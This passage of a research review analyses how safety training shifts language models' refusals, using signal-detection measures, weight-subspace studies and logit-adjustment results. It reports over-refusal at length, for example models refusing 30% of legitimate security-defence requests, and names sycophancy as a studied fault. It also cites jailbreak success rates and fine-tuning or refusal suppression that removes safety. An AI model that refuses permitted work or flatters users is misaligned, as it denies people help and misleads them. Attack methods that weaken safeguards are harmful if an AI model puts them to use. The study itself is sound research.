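Wang and colleagues built charts for two faults, repetition and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), in 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. For each model, they recorded the activity of its MLP units on examples with and without the fault. A classifier selected the few units that best predicted the fault, at most 61 for repetition and 101 for sycophancy, and the main directions of variation among those units became the chart. Every model repeated itself more when activity along the repetition chart was amplified than when it was suppressed,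 by 12 percentage points on average. At least for repetition, then, activity along the chart influences behaviour as well as predicting it.

Wang and colleagues compared training methods on only one of these models, Llama-3.1-8B. They trained it to show more or less of each fault, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO, or one followed by the other. They then measured the overlap between the new chart and the base model's as the average squared cosine of the angles between them. An overlap of 1 means the two charts span the same space, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

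| Training goal | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Fine-tuning, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| More repetition | 0.693 | 0.960 | 0.598 |
| Less repetition | 0.711 | 0.920 | 0.604 |
| More sycophancy | 0.773 | 0.938 | 0.721 |
| Less sycophancy | 0.804 | 0.939 | 0.695 |
| Average | 0.745 | 0.939 | 0.654 |

Supervised fine-tuning turned the charts by about 25 degrees on average, and DPO turned them by about 8. The conclusion that supervised fine-tuning rewrites the model while reward optimisation reweights it is based on this gap. "Reward optimisation" here means DPO, since none of the runs used a separate reward model.

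The contrast may be partly due to DPO's small effect on behaviour. After DPO, the probability of a sycophantic answer was 37% in the model trained towards sycophancy and 34% in the model trained away from it. The corresponding figures for supervised fine-tuning were 89% and 44%. On repetition, the DPO model trained to repeat itself did so slightly less than the one trained not to. A method that barely changes a behaviour is unlikely to change its geometry much. DPO did have a large effect in the run that followed fine-tuning towards repetition. The repetition rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, and the overlap with the base chart fell further, from 0.69 to 0.60. A fair test would compare the methods after they had changed the behaviour by the same amount.

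"Rewriting" is also too strong a word for the effect of supervised fine-tuning. The base model's chart still separated examples with and without the fault 81% to 97% as well as the fine-tuned model's own chart did, so most of the old structure remained usable. The evidence for "reweighting" is indirect, and the study does not show that DPO changed only a threshold. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that which other quantity changed cannot be determined from a preserved chart, and their estimates of occupancy and gain varied with the setting and the measurement method.

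These results bear on refusal only by analogy. Repetition is a text-generation failure that involves no judgement about the request. Sycophancy is closer to refusal because it depends on what the user says and which answers people prefer, but a sycophantic model still answers. The nearest parallel is the rotation of moral content that Reblitz-Richardson found in OLMo-3-7B. It happened during supervised fine-tuning and not later, which fits the pattern, though again in a single model.

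### Three ways of training a model to refuse

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, studied refusal itself. They trained each of three base models in three ways. The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The second used example answers that included a chain of reasoning, written by GPT-4o, about whether the request was safe. The third was ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which, like DPO, learns from chosen and rejected answers but has no reference model to limit drift.

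In the table, the first figure in each cell is the success rate of 420 harmful prompts, most of them disguised or embedded in a jailbreak. The second is the share of 250 harmless but alarming-sounding prompts that the model refused.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5% / 6.0% | 72.1% / 0.4% | 33.3% / 17.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.3% / 59.6% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.4% / 62.4% |
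| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 6.7% / 42.8% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 4.3% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 1.2% / 34.4% | 0.0% / 31.6% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

The training method strongly affected which requests the models refused. With reasoning in the training data, Gemma blocked most attacks and still answered nearly all the harmless prompts. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same requests, almost a third of the attacks succeeded, and Gemma refused more than a third of the harmless prompts. Any account that treats safety training as one kind of change, such as an offset, would have to explain why the same base model and requests led to such different results.

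The ORPO figures are harder to interpret because ORPO was trained on different data. The two kinds of fine-tuning used 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so Nguyen and colleagues gave it 11,179 examples built from the safety data. Its low attack rates could reflect the data as much as the objective. Individual refusals were also somewhat unstable. The same trained model refused 7% of 256 harmless prompts in one run but complied with them in a second.

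Each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods. In all three models, the directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal peaked in the middle layers after ordinary fine-tuning or ORPO, but grew gradually through the network after training with reasoning.

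The most influential components also differed by training method. After ordinary fine-tuning, the most influential one in Llama was an attention head that suppressed refusal. After training with reasoning, it was a late MLP layer that promoted refusal, and after ORPO, influence was spread over several MLP layers. These details are somewhat uncertain because the ranking of components in Gemma changed considerably when Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts.

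These results complicate the division that Wang and colleagues draw between imitation and preference training. For refusal, the content of the example answers seems to have mattered more than whether the training used preferences. However, ORPO is an imperfect test of the division because its objective includes an imitation term, which makes it more like supervised fine-tuning than DPO is.

Nguyen and colleagues provide good evidence that safety training changes internal representations, and that the change depends on the method. They scored whether the models gave harmful answers but did not compare those answers with the base model's, so their results do not show whether training rewrote the distribution of answers the models give when they comply.

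### Whether safety can be separated from usefulness

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested for entanglement in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version to find the directions in which alignment had changed the weights most. They then trained the aligned models further on either mathematics problems or harmful answers. If these directions were specific to safety, the harmful training should have affected them more than the mathematics training did.

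In both kinds of training, about the same share of the weight changes fell along these directions as along random ones. But the changes along these directions had an unusually large effect, raising mathematics scores after one kind of training and harmfulness after the other. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is generally sensitive to changes in these directions, so any training along them is effective.

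They also trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers and tried to filter out the harm. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the full mixture raised mathematics accuracy from 61% to 73% and harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale of 1 to 5. Restricting the weight change to the leading half of the alignment directions gave 65% and 1.69, keeping about a third of the gain in mathematics and about two fifths of the rise in harmfulness. Removing the leading directions instead also lowered both usefulness and harmfulness.

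Direct comparisons of the weight changes supported the same conclusion. The changes from harmful training overlapped more with those from mathematics training than with those from alignment, although alignment and harmful training push the same behaviour in opposite directions. The results also held when Ponkshe and colleagues replaced general alignment with training on safety data alone, including a version that used only DPO. The models' activations for two sets of harmful prompts were not consistently more alike than their activations for harmful and mathematical prompts.

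This finding is compatible with the evidence that a single direction controls refusal. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the directions that carry most of the variation, and a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones may carry very little of it. Wang and colleagues likewise note about their charts that a high-variance direction need not distinguish one behaviour from another. The study by Ponkshe and colleagues is strong evidence against defences that filter out the main directions of a weight change, but it doesn't show that safety has no distinct features.

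Entanglement also varies between models. Nguyen and colleagues added the refusal direction to their trained models and tested general knowledge on 200 multiple-choice questions. For Llama after ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 35.5% to 16.5% at a moderate strength and to zero at twice that strength. Gemma's accuracy stayed within a few points of where it started. Activations differ in scale between models, so the same nominal strength may have disturbed Llama more.

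Other work finds that safety features are more cleanly separated from general capabilities. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that changes only the directions for harmfulness and refusal, and reports more resistance to attacks with no loss of general capability. If these directions were inseparable from other abilities, changing them should have damaged those abilities.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) provide the most informative counterexample in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They identified weights that contributed to harmful answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks, then set them to zero. Disabling at most about 0.001% of a model's parameters sharply reduced harmful answers, even when the researchers had also suppressed refusal. Scores on general benchmarks mostly held up, with the largest drop in instruction following.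 The same procedure could not isolate factual knowledge, so the method does not find this separation everywhere.

This separation was much clearer in aligned models than in their pretrained versions. Orgad and colleagues followed OLMo-3-7B through its training. After pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, most of the apparent separation disappeared when they suppressed refusal, but from the DPO stage onwards it remained. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, showed no separation when refusal was suppressed.

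Alignment training thus appears to reorganise the weights that produce harmful answers, not just block those answers. That counts against the simplest re-weighting account. It also counts against full entanglement, since the training made harmful answers easier to separate from useful ones. Orgad and colleagues note that they had no controlled experiment to distinguish the effect of alignment from that of additional training in general. Their result is compatible with that of Ponkshe and colleagues, because a few individual weights may be specific to harmful answers even when the broad directions of change are not.

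### Changes in answers that have nothing to do with refusal

If post-training changed only the odds of refusing, a model's answers to harmless questions would keep their old probabilities. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested this indirectly by measuring how well models predict people's responses in psychology experiments. The data set, Psych-201, contains transcripts from hundreds of experiments, with about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. In a typical task, participants press one key if a string of letters is an English word and another if it is not. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to each person's actual response.

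Base models predicted people's behavior better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. The average effect size was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning, 0.14 for reasoning training and 0.07 for training on images. These effects are small, but in the Qwen family the effect of instruction tuning grew with each generation, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved. The losses were largest in language and reasoning tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models reproduce human biases and shortcuts that reasoning training replaces with correct answers.

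Post-training changed which responses the models ranked highest, as well as how confident they were. Binz and colleagues found that each model's most probable response matched the human choice less often after post-training. If post-training had only made the models more confident, it would have raised the probability of that response without changing the order of the responses, and the match rate would have stayed the same.

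This is direct evidence that post-training changes the distribution of a model's answers when it complies, on tasks where refusal hardly arises. However, it concerns post-training as a whole, which targets helpfulness and correctness as well as safety, so refusal training may have contributed little or nothing to the effect. The effect also seems avoidable, since Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses, predicted people better than it did before that fine-tuning, even on experiments outside its training data.

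### Whether any ability has gone

None of these studies identifies an ability that a model had before safety training and that no elicitation method could recover afterwards. Some of their results suggest that abilities remain. Ponkshe and colleagues made aligned models more harmful with 4,000 training examples, although the training itself may have supplied the ability. Wang and colleagues compared ten base models with their instruction-tuned releases and found that steering affected repetition more in the tuned model in seven of the ten pairs, so post-training had evidently not erased even this unwanted behavior.

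Lower test scores are weak evidence that a model has lost an ability. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, versions of Gemma trained from the same base model scored 53% to 55% on the knowledge questions after ordinary fine-tuning, but 40% to 44% after training with reasoning. The gap could come from lost knowledge or from the format of the answers, and Nguyen and colleagues did not try to restore the higher scores.

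People who think safety training leaves everything important in place can therefore accept most of this evidence. They reply that a network can represent or use an ability differently without losing it, much as old skills survive beneath a small added transformation in the wrapper account. Nguyen and colleagues cite Du and colleagues (2025), who found that post-training changes the refusal direction but keeps the base model's representations of knowledge.

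Orgad and colleagues also support the reply, despite their evidence of reorganisation. They write that safety training calibrates a refusal gate "without modifying the underlying capabilities". After they disabled the weights behind harmful answers, their models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the dangers. Further training on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers. If abilities can survive such a targeted attempt to disable them, ordinary safety training is unlikely to destroy them.

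The reply is weaker on what a model can do than on what it knows, because explaining why a request is dangerous is much easier than carrying it out. In some cases, the retrained models produced text with the structure of a harmful answer but no usable content, and a test that graded only form would have counted this as full recovery. These cases show that a model can discuss a harmful subject without being able to give competent help with it. They don't show that refusal training has this effect, since the content was missing after deliberate damage to the weights.

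Whether "nothing important is lost" also depends on how the model will be used. A developer worried about misuse needs to know whether people who try hard enough can still get dangerous help from it. A psychologist who uses a model to simulate human participants needs the original distribution of answers. If training makes the answers more correct but less like people's answers, the model has lost something the psychologist needs, even if it keeps every skill.

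## Whether the shift is the same for every request

If fine-tuning changed only the prior, it would raise the log-odds of refusal by the same amount for a question about baking as for one about bombs. Testing this requires both harmless and harmful requests, because a model that starts refusing more harmful requests may have become better at telling them apart from harmless ones, or more likely to refuse anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals in noise, has a separate measure for each possibility.

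### Discriminability and criterion

Here the signal is harm, and a refusal counts as reporting it. The hit rate H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of harmless ones. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The two measures are

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

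Discriminability, d', is how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests. The criterion, c, is how much evidence of harm is required for a refusal, so a lower c means more refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

The formulas assume that the evidence of harm in a request is a single number e. Its values follow two bell curves with a spread of 1, centred on −d'/2 for harmless requests and +d'/2 for harmful ones, and the model refuses when e is greater than c. For an ideal calibrated observer, Bayes' rule gives

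log-odds of harm = d' × e + log prior odds

Suppose the observer refuses whenever this total passes a fixed threshold. Adding an offset δ to the log-odds lowers the evidence needed to reach the threshold by δ/d', so c changes by −δ/d'. The bell curves don't move, so d' doesn't change.

| | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38% | 0.35% | 2.4 | 1.5 |
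| After an offset of 2.4 | 76% | 4.5% | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| After better discrimination | 76% | 0.35% | 3.4 | 1.0 |

The offset doubles refusals of harmful requests and multiplies refusals of harmless ones by 13. The last two rows would look the same in an evaluation that used only harmful requests. If the model samples its answers instead of applying a threshold, the randomness adds noise and the measured d' in this example is about 1.9, but a constant offset still barely changes it.

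A stable d' is weak evidence for a constant offset. Doubling every log-odds would keep the requests in the same order, so d' would not change at a suitable threshold. Offsets that differ between medicine and law could also average out. A change in d' does not rule out a constant offset either, because a constant offset can alter the measured value if the two bell curves have different spreads. If refusals rise for harmful requests and fall for harmless ones, the offset is not constant, because a constant offset moves all refusal probabilities in the same direction. This check does not assume bell curves.

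### Shifts without training

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured both quantities in 13 models while varying the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. They wrote eight families of prompts at three levels of explicitness, with priorities such as answering directly, refusing or asking for clarification.

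The study compared influences using partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor explains once the other factors are accounted for. Prompt family explained .286 of the variation in the criterion (c) but only .080 in discriminability (d'). In every model, c was lower under prompts that favoured refusing than under prompts that favoured answering, with averages of 0.30 and 0.55. At a d' of 2.4, close to the study's average, this difference is an offset of about 0.6, which nearly doubles the odds of refusing. More explicit prompts also lowered the criterion but did not significantly change discriminability.

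The study changed the instructions, not the weights, so it doesn't measure what safety training does. Its most relevant result for training is that model identity explained .914 of the variation in discriminability (d'). This means d' must depend largely on something that differs between models before they receive any system prompt, which could be size, pretraining or safety training. The figures for the newest models are also rough, because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each, compared with 850 for the other ten. Among those ten, the prompt family still mattered much more for the criterion (.360) than for discriminability (.063).

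An even simpler change to the input has a similar effect. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached an empty white picture to requests that never mentioned an image. They tested 17 models, some with reasoning both on and off, giving 22 settings. In 14 of these, the picture clearly changed how often the model refused both harmless and harmful requests. Some models refused more of both, and others refused fewer of both.

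In Qwen3-VL-2B, refusals of harmless requests rose from 40% to 74% and refusals of harmful ones from 90% to 97%. These rises of 34 and 7 percentage points are 1.5 and 1.2 in log-odds, which is close to what a constant offset predicts. Not every setting fit a constant offset this well. Discriminability showed no clear change in 11 settings, fell in eight and rose in three.

Training can produce the same pattern when designed to do so. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how models decide whether an action is warranted, such as using a humidifier in a very dry room. The task involved no refusals. They added a fixed direction to a model's internal states to make it more likely to say yes, then trained the original model to imitate the altered copy. In four models, this moved the criterion with no significant change in sensitivity, their counterpart of d'. Ordinary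 supervised training on correct answers changed both.

### Base models and their safety-trained versions

In *Logit-Gap Steering*, Li and Liu (2025) measured the gap between the highest refusal logit and the highest affirmative logit at the start of the answer, using 520 harmful prompts. In the three model families they compared, the average gap was larger in the aligned model than in its base model, by 5.0, 11.4 and 11.6. In two aligned models, refusal logits were also higher on harmful prompts than on neutral ones. The paper doesn't report this comparison for the base models, so the difference may partly predate alignment.

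The size of these shifts is evidence against a constant offset. The gap is only a rough measure of the log-odds of refusing, but if fine-tuning added 11.4 to those log-odds for every request, a model that refuses fewer than 5% of harmless requests after fine-tuning would have refused fewer than about one in a million before it. Base models refuse more often than that. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 2.1% of harmless prompts.

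Two studies described earlier, by Neuwinger and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues, tested base models and their trained versions on both kinds of prompt. The table converts their percentages into changes in log-odds. For harmful prompts, it uses the odds that an attack fails, which are not quite the same as the odds that the model refuses.

| Model and training | Rise in log-odds, harmful prompts | Rise in log-odds, harmless prompts |
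|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, official release | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Apertus, official release | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning with reasoning | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ORPO | 5.1 | 2.1 |

Unequal numbers within a row prove little, because averages over varied prompts are a poor guide to the offset, as explained earlier.

The last three rows are harder to dismiss because they share a base model and a set of prompts. ORPO had a larger effect on refusal than ordinary fine-tuning for the harmful prompts but a smaller effect for the harmless ones. If each method had added a constant offset, the method with the larger offset would have raised refusal more for both. At least one method must therefore have shifted different requests by different amounts.

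Ordinary fine-tuning seems to have shifted the model's outputs more on the harmless prompts than on the harmful ones. This is less surprising given that the harmless prompts sounded alarming and most of the harmful ones were disguised.

### When training moves the criterion and when it improves discrimination

Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, gave five models further safety training and tested them on 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful Arabic prompts. The models had already learned to follow instructions and to refuse some requests, so the results show the effect of additional training, not of the whole process. Their refusal rates before and after supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of refusals and helpful answers give these values:

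| Model | d' before | d' after | c before | c after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 1.95 | 2.40 | −0.11 | −0.23 |
| Fanar-1-9B | 1.22 | 2.36 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.08 | 2.23 | 0.21 | −0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.87 | 2.21 | 0.38 | −0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.91 | 2.33 | 0.43 | −0.27 |

Training mostly moved the criterion in Llama and mostly improved discrimination (d') in Fanar. After training, ALLaM and Fanar refused more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones, which a constant offset cannot produce. The improvements in d' are probably best cases, because Zbib and colleagues tried several mixtures for each model and selected the best performer on these same prompts.

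A later stage of DPO came closer to a pure shift in some models. Llama's criterion fell further, from −0.34 to −0.64, while its d' barely changed, from 2.23 to 2.26. Qwen2.5-7B became less inclined to refuse, with its criterion rising from −0.27 to −0.08, and its d' also barely changed, from 2.33 to 2.35. ALLaM and Qwen2.5-3B became less inclined to refuse too, but their d' fell by about 0.2. DPO can therefore move the criterion in either direction, even after similar preparation.

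Models trained on refusals alone were much less selective about what they refused. Three of them were refusing more than 80% of harmless prompts within 10 training steps, and both Qwen models were doing so within 30. Nothing in such data penalises refusing a harmless request, so the same large shift toward refusal on every request fits the data well. Adding helpful examples raises the loss for that uniform shift and trains the model to tell requests apart.

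The models' learned selectivity did not fully carry over to Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters. On a smaller set of Arabizi prompts, the trained version of Qwen2.5-3B refused 35% of harmful requests, up from 23%. Its criterion fell by 0.27 on this set, compared with 0.73 on the main set. The training data were in standard Arabic, which may explain the difference, though Zbib and colleagues did not test this.

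A widening gap between refusal percentages needs careful interpretation. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) asked models survey questions about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. OLMo-3-32B refused 9% of the sensitive questions after supervised fine-tuning, 19% after DPO and 36% after final reinforcement learning. By then it refused sensitive questions 25 percentage points more often than benign ones. Zahraei and colleagues interpret the growing gap as evidence of a gate that targets sensitive topics.

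A constant offset would also have widened the gap. If the model had refused 3% of benign questions after supervised fine-tuning, adding 1.7 to the log-odds of refusal for every question would have raised that to 14% and the gap from 6 points to 21. The result therefore doesn't establish that the offset was larger for sensitive questions. The answers the model still gave agreed with the survey about as well after the final stage as before it (0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect), which fits the view that refusals rose without damage to the answers.

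### Why some harmless requests move more than others

Refusals of harmless requests, or over-refusals, show which features of a request the offset depends on. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned three base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 refusals. The two larger models came to reject over 90% of toxic prompts, but their refusal rate on prompts that only sounded toxic, such as "How to kill a python process", rose above 20%. The two rates rose together during training. In the early and middle parts of one run, the model had about a 10% probability of refusing even a question about how hurricanes form.

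In their explanation, training the model to give answer y to prompt x also changes the probability of y for another prompt x', roughly in proportion to a similarity K(x', x). This similarity measures how far the two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way. Each refusal in the training data therefore makes the model more likely to refuse every other prompt, by an amount that depends on that prompt's similarity to the harmful example. So the shift differs between requests and can affect harmless ones.

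Lu and colleagues estimated K for the first token of the answer, using 25 prompts of each kind. Toxic and seemingly toxic prompts were highly similar throughout training. They added a stage before safety training that pushed the internal representations of the two kinds apart. The same safety training then caused fewer over-refusals and kept most of its protection. Because the refusal data were the same, this is good evidence that the offsets depend on how the model represents requests before it learns to refuse them.

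If training on refusals makes a model more likely to refuse similar prompts, training on helpful answers should make it more likely to comply with similar prompts. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) provides some support for this. It compares training on generic harmless instructions with training on harmless requests built around the same trigger words as the harmful data. Words that sound dangerous can have routine uses, as "inject", "drop" and "execute" do in database programming. The generic instructions led to strong over-refusal, and the matched requests led to much less. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) suggests that the stock phrase at the start of a typical refusal becomes associated with surface cues such as trigger words because the two keep occurring together in safety data.

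The same problem appears in real work. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend computer systems against attack, so all the requests were legitimate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, all now well behind the frontier, refused 30.5% of requests that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the others. They also refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the user's authorisation, compared with 11.6% of those that did not. Removing these statements from the same requests lowered their refusal rate to 13.7%.

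Keywords only partly explain which requests models refuse. Campbell and colleagues tried to predict refusals from offensive terms and statements of authorisation, and did little better than chance. Numerical representations of the whole prompt predicted refusals well. Without a comparison to the base models, we cannot tell how much of this pattern safety training caused.

### When a fixed logit bias can replace training

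If safety training always added the same offset to the logits, a developer might hope to reproduce it by adding fixed numbers to the logits of words such as "sorry". Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, work out when this is possible. They consider adding one vector δ, with a number for each token in the vocabulary, to the logits at every step of every answer.

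The comparison is with the optimum of penalised reward training, derived earlier. At each step, the ideal correction to the logit of token y is log Z(x, prefix, y). Here Z is the average of exp(reward/τ) over the ways the original model might finish the answer after choosing y, and τ is the strength of the penalty (β in the earlier derivation). A fixed vector reproduces the optimum exactly if

log Z(x, prefix, y) = δ(y) + a term that does not depend on y

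for every request and every partial answer. The extra term cancels in the softmax. In other words, choosing one token over another must always be worth the same amount, whatever the request and whatever the model has already written.

Refusal violates this condition even when the reward depends only on whether the answer refuses. Suppose the first token determines whether it does. At the first token, every refusal token should gain the same fixed amount over every compliance token, so one vector works. From the second token on, all tokens lead to the same reward, so the ideal correction is zero, but a fixed vector would keep promoting "cannot" in the middle of a chemistry explanation. A constant offset between classes of answer therefore differs from a constant bias on tokens, although under this assumption a bias applied only at the first token could imitate it. If the ideal offset varies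 between requests, no fixed vector will work.

Cohen and colleagues also bound the loss when the condition holds only approximately. With rewards between 0 and R, the gain in average reward over the original model is at least

(V₀/R) × (1 − exp(−R/τ)) − R × ε × √(T/8)

V₀ is the average variance of the reward under the original model, ε is the largest error in the correction at any step, and T is the number of tokens. If R is 1, V₀ is at most 0.25. For an answer of 100 tokens, the bound then guarantees an improvement only if ε is below about 0.07, which is very small for a correction to a whole vocabulary. The method may still work with a larger error. In the experiments, a fixed vector improved accuracy on mathematics and reasoning tests, but the experiments did not test refusals.

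### Using the prior estimators on refusals

The estimators for an unknown prior can be applied to a model's refusals by counting each refusal as a classifier's "harmful" label. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B that Zbib and colleagues tested refused 92.4% of harmful prompts and 18.6% of harmless ones. If it refused 25% of new requests of the same kinds, the confusion-matrix formula would give the share of harmful requests as (25 − 18.6)/(92.4 − 18.6), or about 9%. This is an estimate of the mix of requests and does not measure the effect of training.

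To estimate the effect of training, a researcher could adapt the maximum-likelihood approach to a fixed set of prompts:

1. Sample many answers to each prompt from the model before and after safety training, and count the refusals.
2. Find the single offset that, when added to every old log-odds, best explains the new counts.
3. Fit the counts again with separate offsets for different kinds of request and a slope that can differ from 1.
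4. Use a likelihood-ratio test to check whether the more flexible version fits better than chance would allow.

Li and Liu came closest to a full test because they compared base and aligned models prompt by prompt, but only for harmful prompts and only at the first token. Several obstacles make a full test difficult.

**Responses don't divide cleanly into refusals and non-refusals.** In the study by Gupta and Tanwisuth, about a third of all responses asked for clarification, roughly twice as many as refused outright, and the calculation of d' counted these clarifying responses as non-refusals. Zbib and colleagues had people check 44 answers that did not effectively refuse a harmful prompt. Only 25 were harmful, and the others were partial refusals, safe redirections or confused replies. Newer training makes the division even less clear. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes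 how OpenAI replaced refusal training with training for safe and helpful answers, which it used for GPT-5 Thinking. A model trained this way may refuse less often without becoming more likely to give harmful answers.

Because an answer is many tokens long, the probability of refusing is a sum over an enormous number of possible texts. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) handles the same problem for factual questions by sampling many answers and using a second model to sort them into classes by meaning. The share of samples in a class then estimates its probability. The same approach would work for refusals, but rare ones need many samples. If a model refuses a prompt 0.1% of the time, a hundred samples will contain no refusals about nine times in ten. This makes the log-odds hard to estimate for rarely refused harmless prompts, where a constant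 offset makes its most distinctive prediction.

**The mix of requests within each class changes.** Label shift requires p(x|y) to stay the same, so the refused requests must be the same mixture before and after training. On a fixed set of prompts, even a constant offset to the log-odds of refusal breaks this condition. For example, if half the requests have a 1% chance of refusal and the other half have a 50% chance, the low-risk half supplies 2% of the refusals. An offset of 2.94 raises the two probabilities to 16% and 95%, and the low-risk half then supplies 14% of the refusals. A confusion matrix that treats the old model's refusals as the true classes therefore can't be reused for the new model. Human labels avoid this problem, but they describe which requests deserve a refusal, not which ones the model used to refuse.

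**Post-training damages calibration.** Maximum likelihood treats a model's probabilities as accurate. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are well calibrated over the meanings of their answers when they answer briefly or in a sentence. If 70% of such a model's sampled answers share a meaning, that answer is right about 70% of the time. Instruction-tuned models and base models that reasoned step by step were not reliably calibrated, across sizes from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

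Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining produces this calibration as a by-product. If a model were consistently too confident in some class of answers, lowering the probability of that class would reduce its prediction error, and pretraining should make such an easy improvement. This works only if the model can tell, before it starts writing, how likely its answer is to fall in each class. Reinforcement learning rewards something other than accurate prediction, so it removes the pressure that kept the probabilities calibrated.

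More recent work also attributes miscalibration to post-training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are significantly worse calibrated than base models, whichever chat format they use. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes part of the problem to tests that score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which makes guessing the better strategy. These findings concern whether answers are correct. For refusals, calibration would mean that among requests a model refuses with 80% probability, people judge that 80% should be refused, and that depends on who is judging.

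*BaseCal* (2026) uses signals from the base model to correct the confidence of its post-trained version, and cites an earlier method that tunes a temperature until the two models' probabilities match. Matching refusal probabilities to the base model's in this way would remove some of the difference that the test is meant to measure, so the calibration has to come from labelled requests instead, with a separate constant for refusal.

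## Whether correcting the logits brings lost classes back

An offset is easier to measure in an image classifier than in a language model, because each test picture has one correct class, the classifier gives every class a probability in a single step, and nobody has to judge whether an answer counts as a refusal. Researchers can take a classifier that has almost stopped predicting certain classes, correct its logits, and count how many correct predictions return.

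### Good features and a biased final layer

Classifiers trained on long-tailed data usually do badly on the rare classes. *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Kang, Xie and colleagues, 2019) tested two possible explanations. The network's features (the numbers it passes to its final layer) might not distinguish the rare classes, or the features might be good and the final layer might favour the common classes.

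Their main data set was ImageNet-LT, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with between 5 and 1,280 training images each. They trained a network in the ordinary way, kept its features fixed, and replaced the final layer using one of several methods:

- **Retraining** fits a new final layer to data in which every class appears equally often.
- **Nearest class mean** averages the features of each class's training images and assigns a new image to the class with the closest average.
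- **Weight normalisation** shrinks the longer weight vectors, because ordinary training had given common classes longer ones.

The table shows accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of images per class.

| Final layer | Classes with over 100 training images | Classes with under 20 | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.9% | 7.7% | 44.4% |
| Retrained | 61.8% | 27.4% | 49.6% |
| Nearest class mean | 56.6% | 28.1% | 47.3% |
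| Normalised weights | 59.1% | 30.7% | 49.4% |

Each replacement more than tripled accuracy on the rare classes and lowered it by 4 to 9 percentage points on the common ones. The features therefore contained information about rare classes that the original final layer did not use. When Kang and colleagues retrained the whole network on balanced data, overall accuracy was lower, at 46.3%, than when they retrained only the final layer.

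Retraining the final layer can correct more than a wrong prior because it can change every weight in the layer. Logit adjustment is a stricter test of whether the prior is wrong because it adds only one number to each class's logit. Menon and colleagues found that it lowered balanced error by 3 to 5 percentage points on four data sets, for example from 53.1% to 49.7% on ImageNet-LT.

These averages combine gains on rare classes with losses on common ones. *Beyond Logit Adjustment* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the two separately for images whose correct class was among the model's ten best guesses. On ImageNet-LT, logit adjustment raised accuracy from 47.4% to 59.5% for the rarer four fifths of classes and lowered it from 76.7% to 68.1% for the most common fifth.

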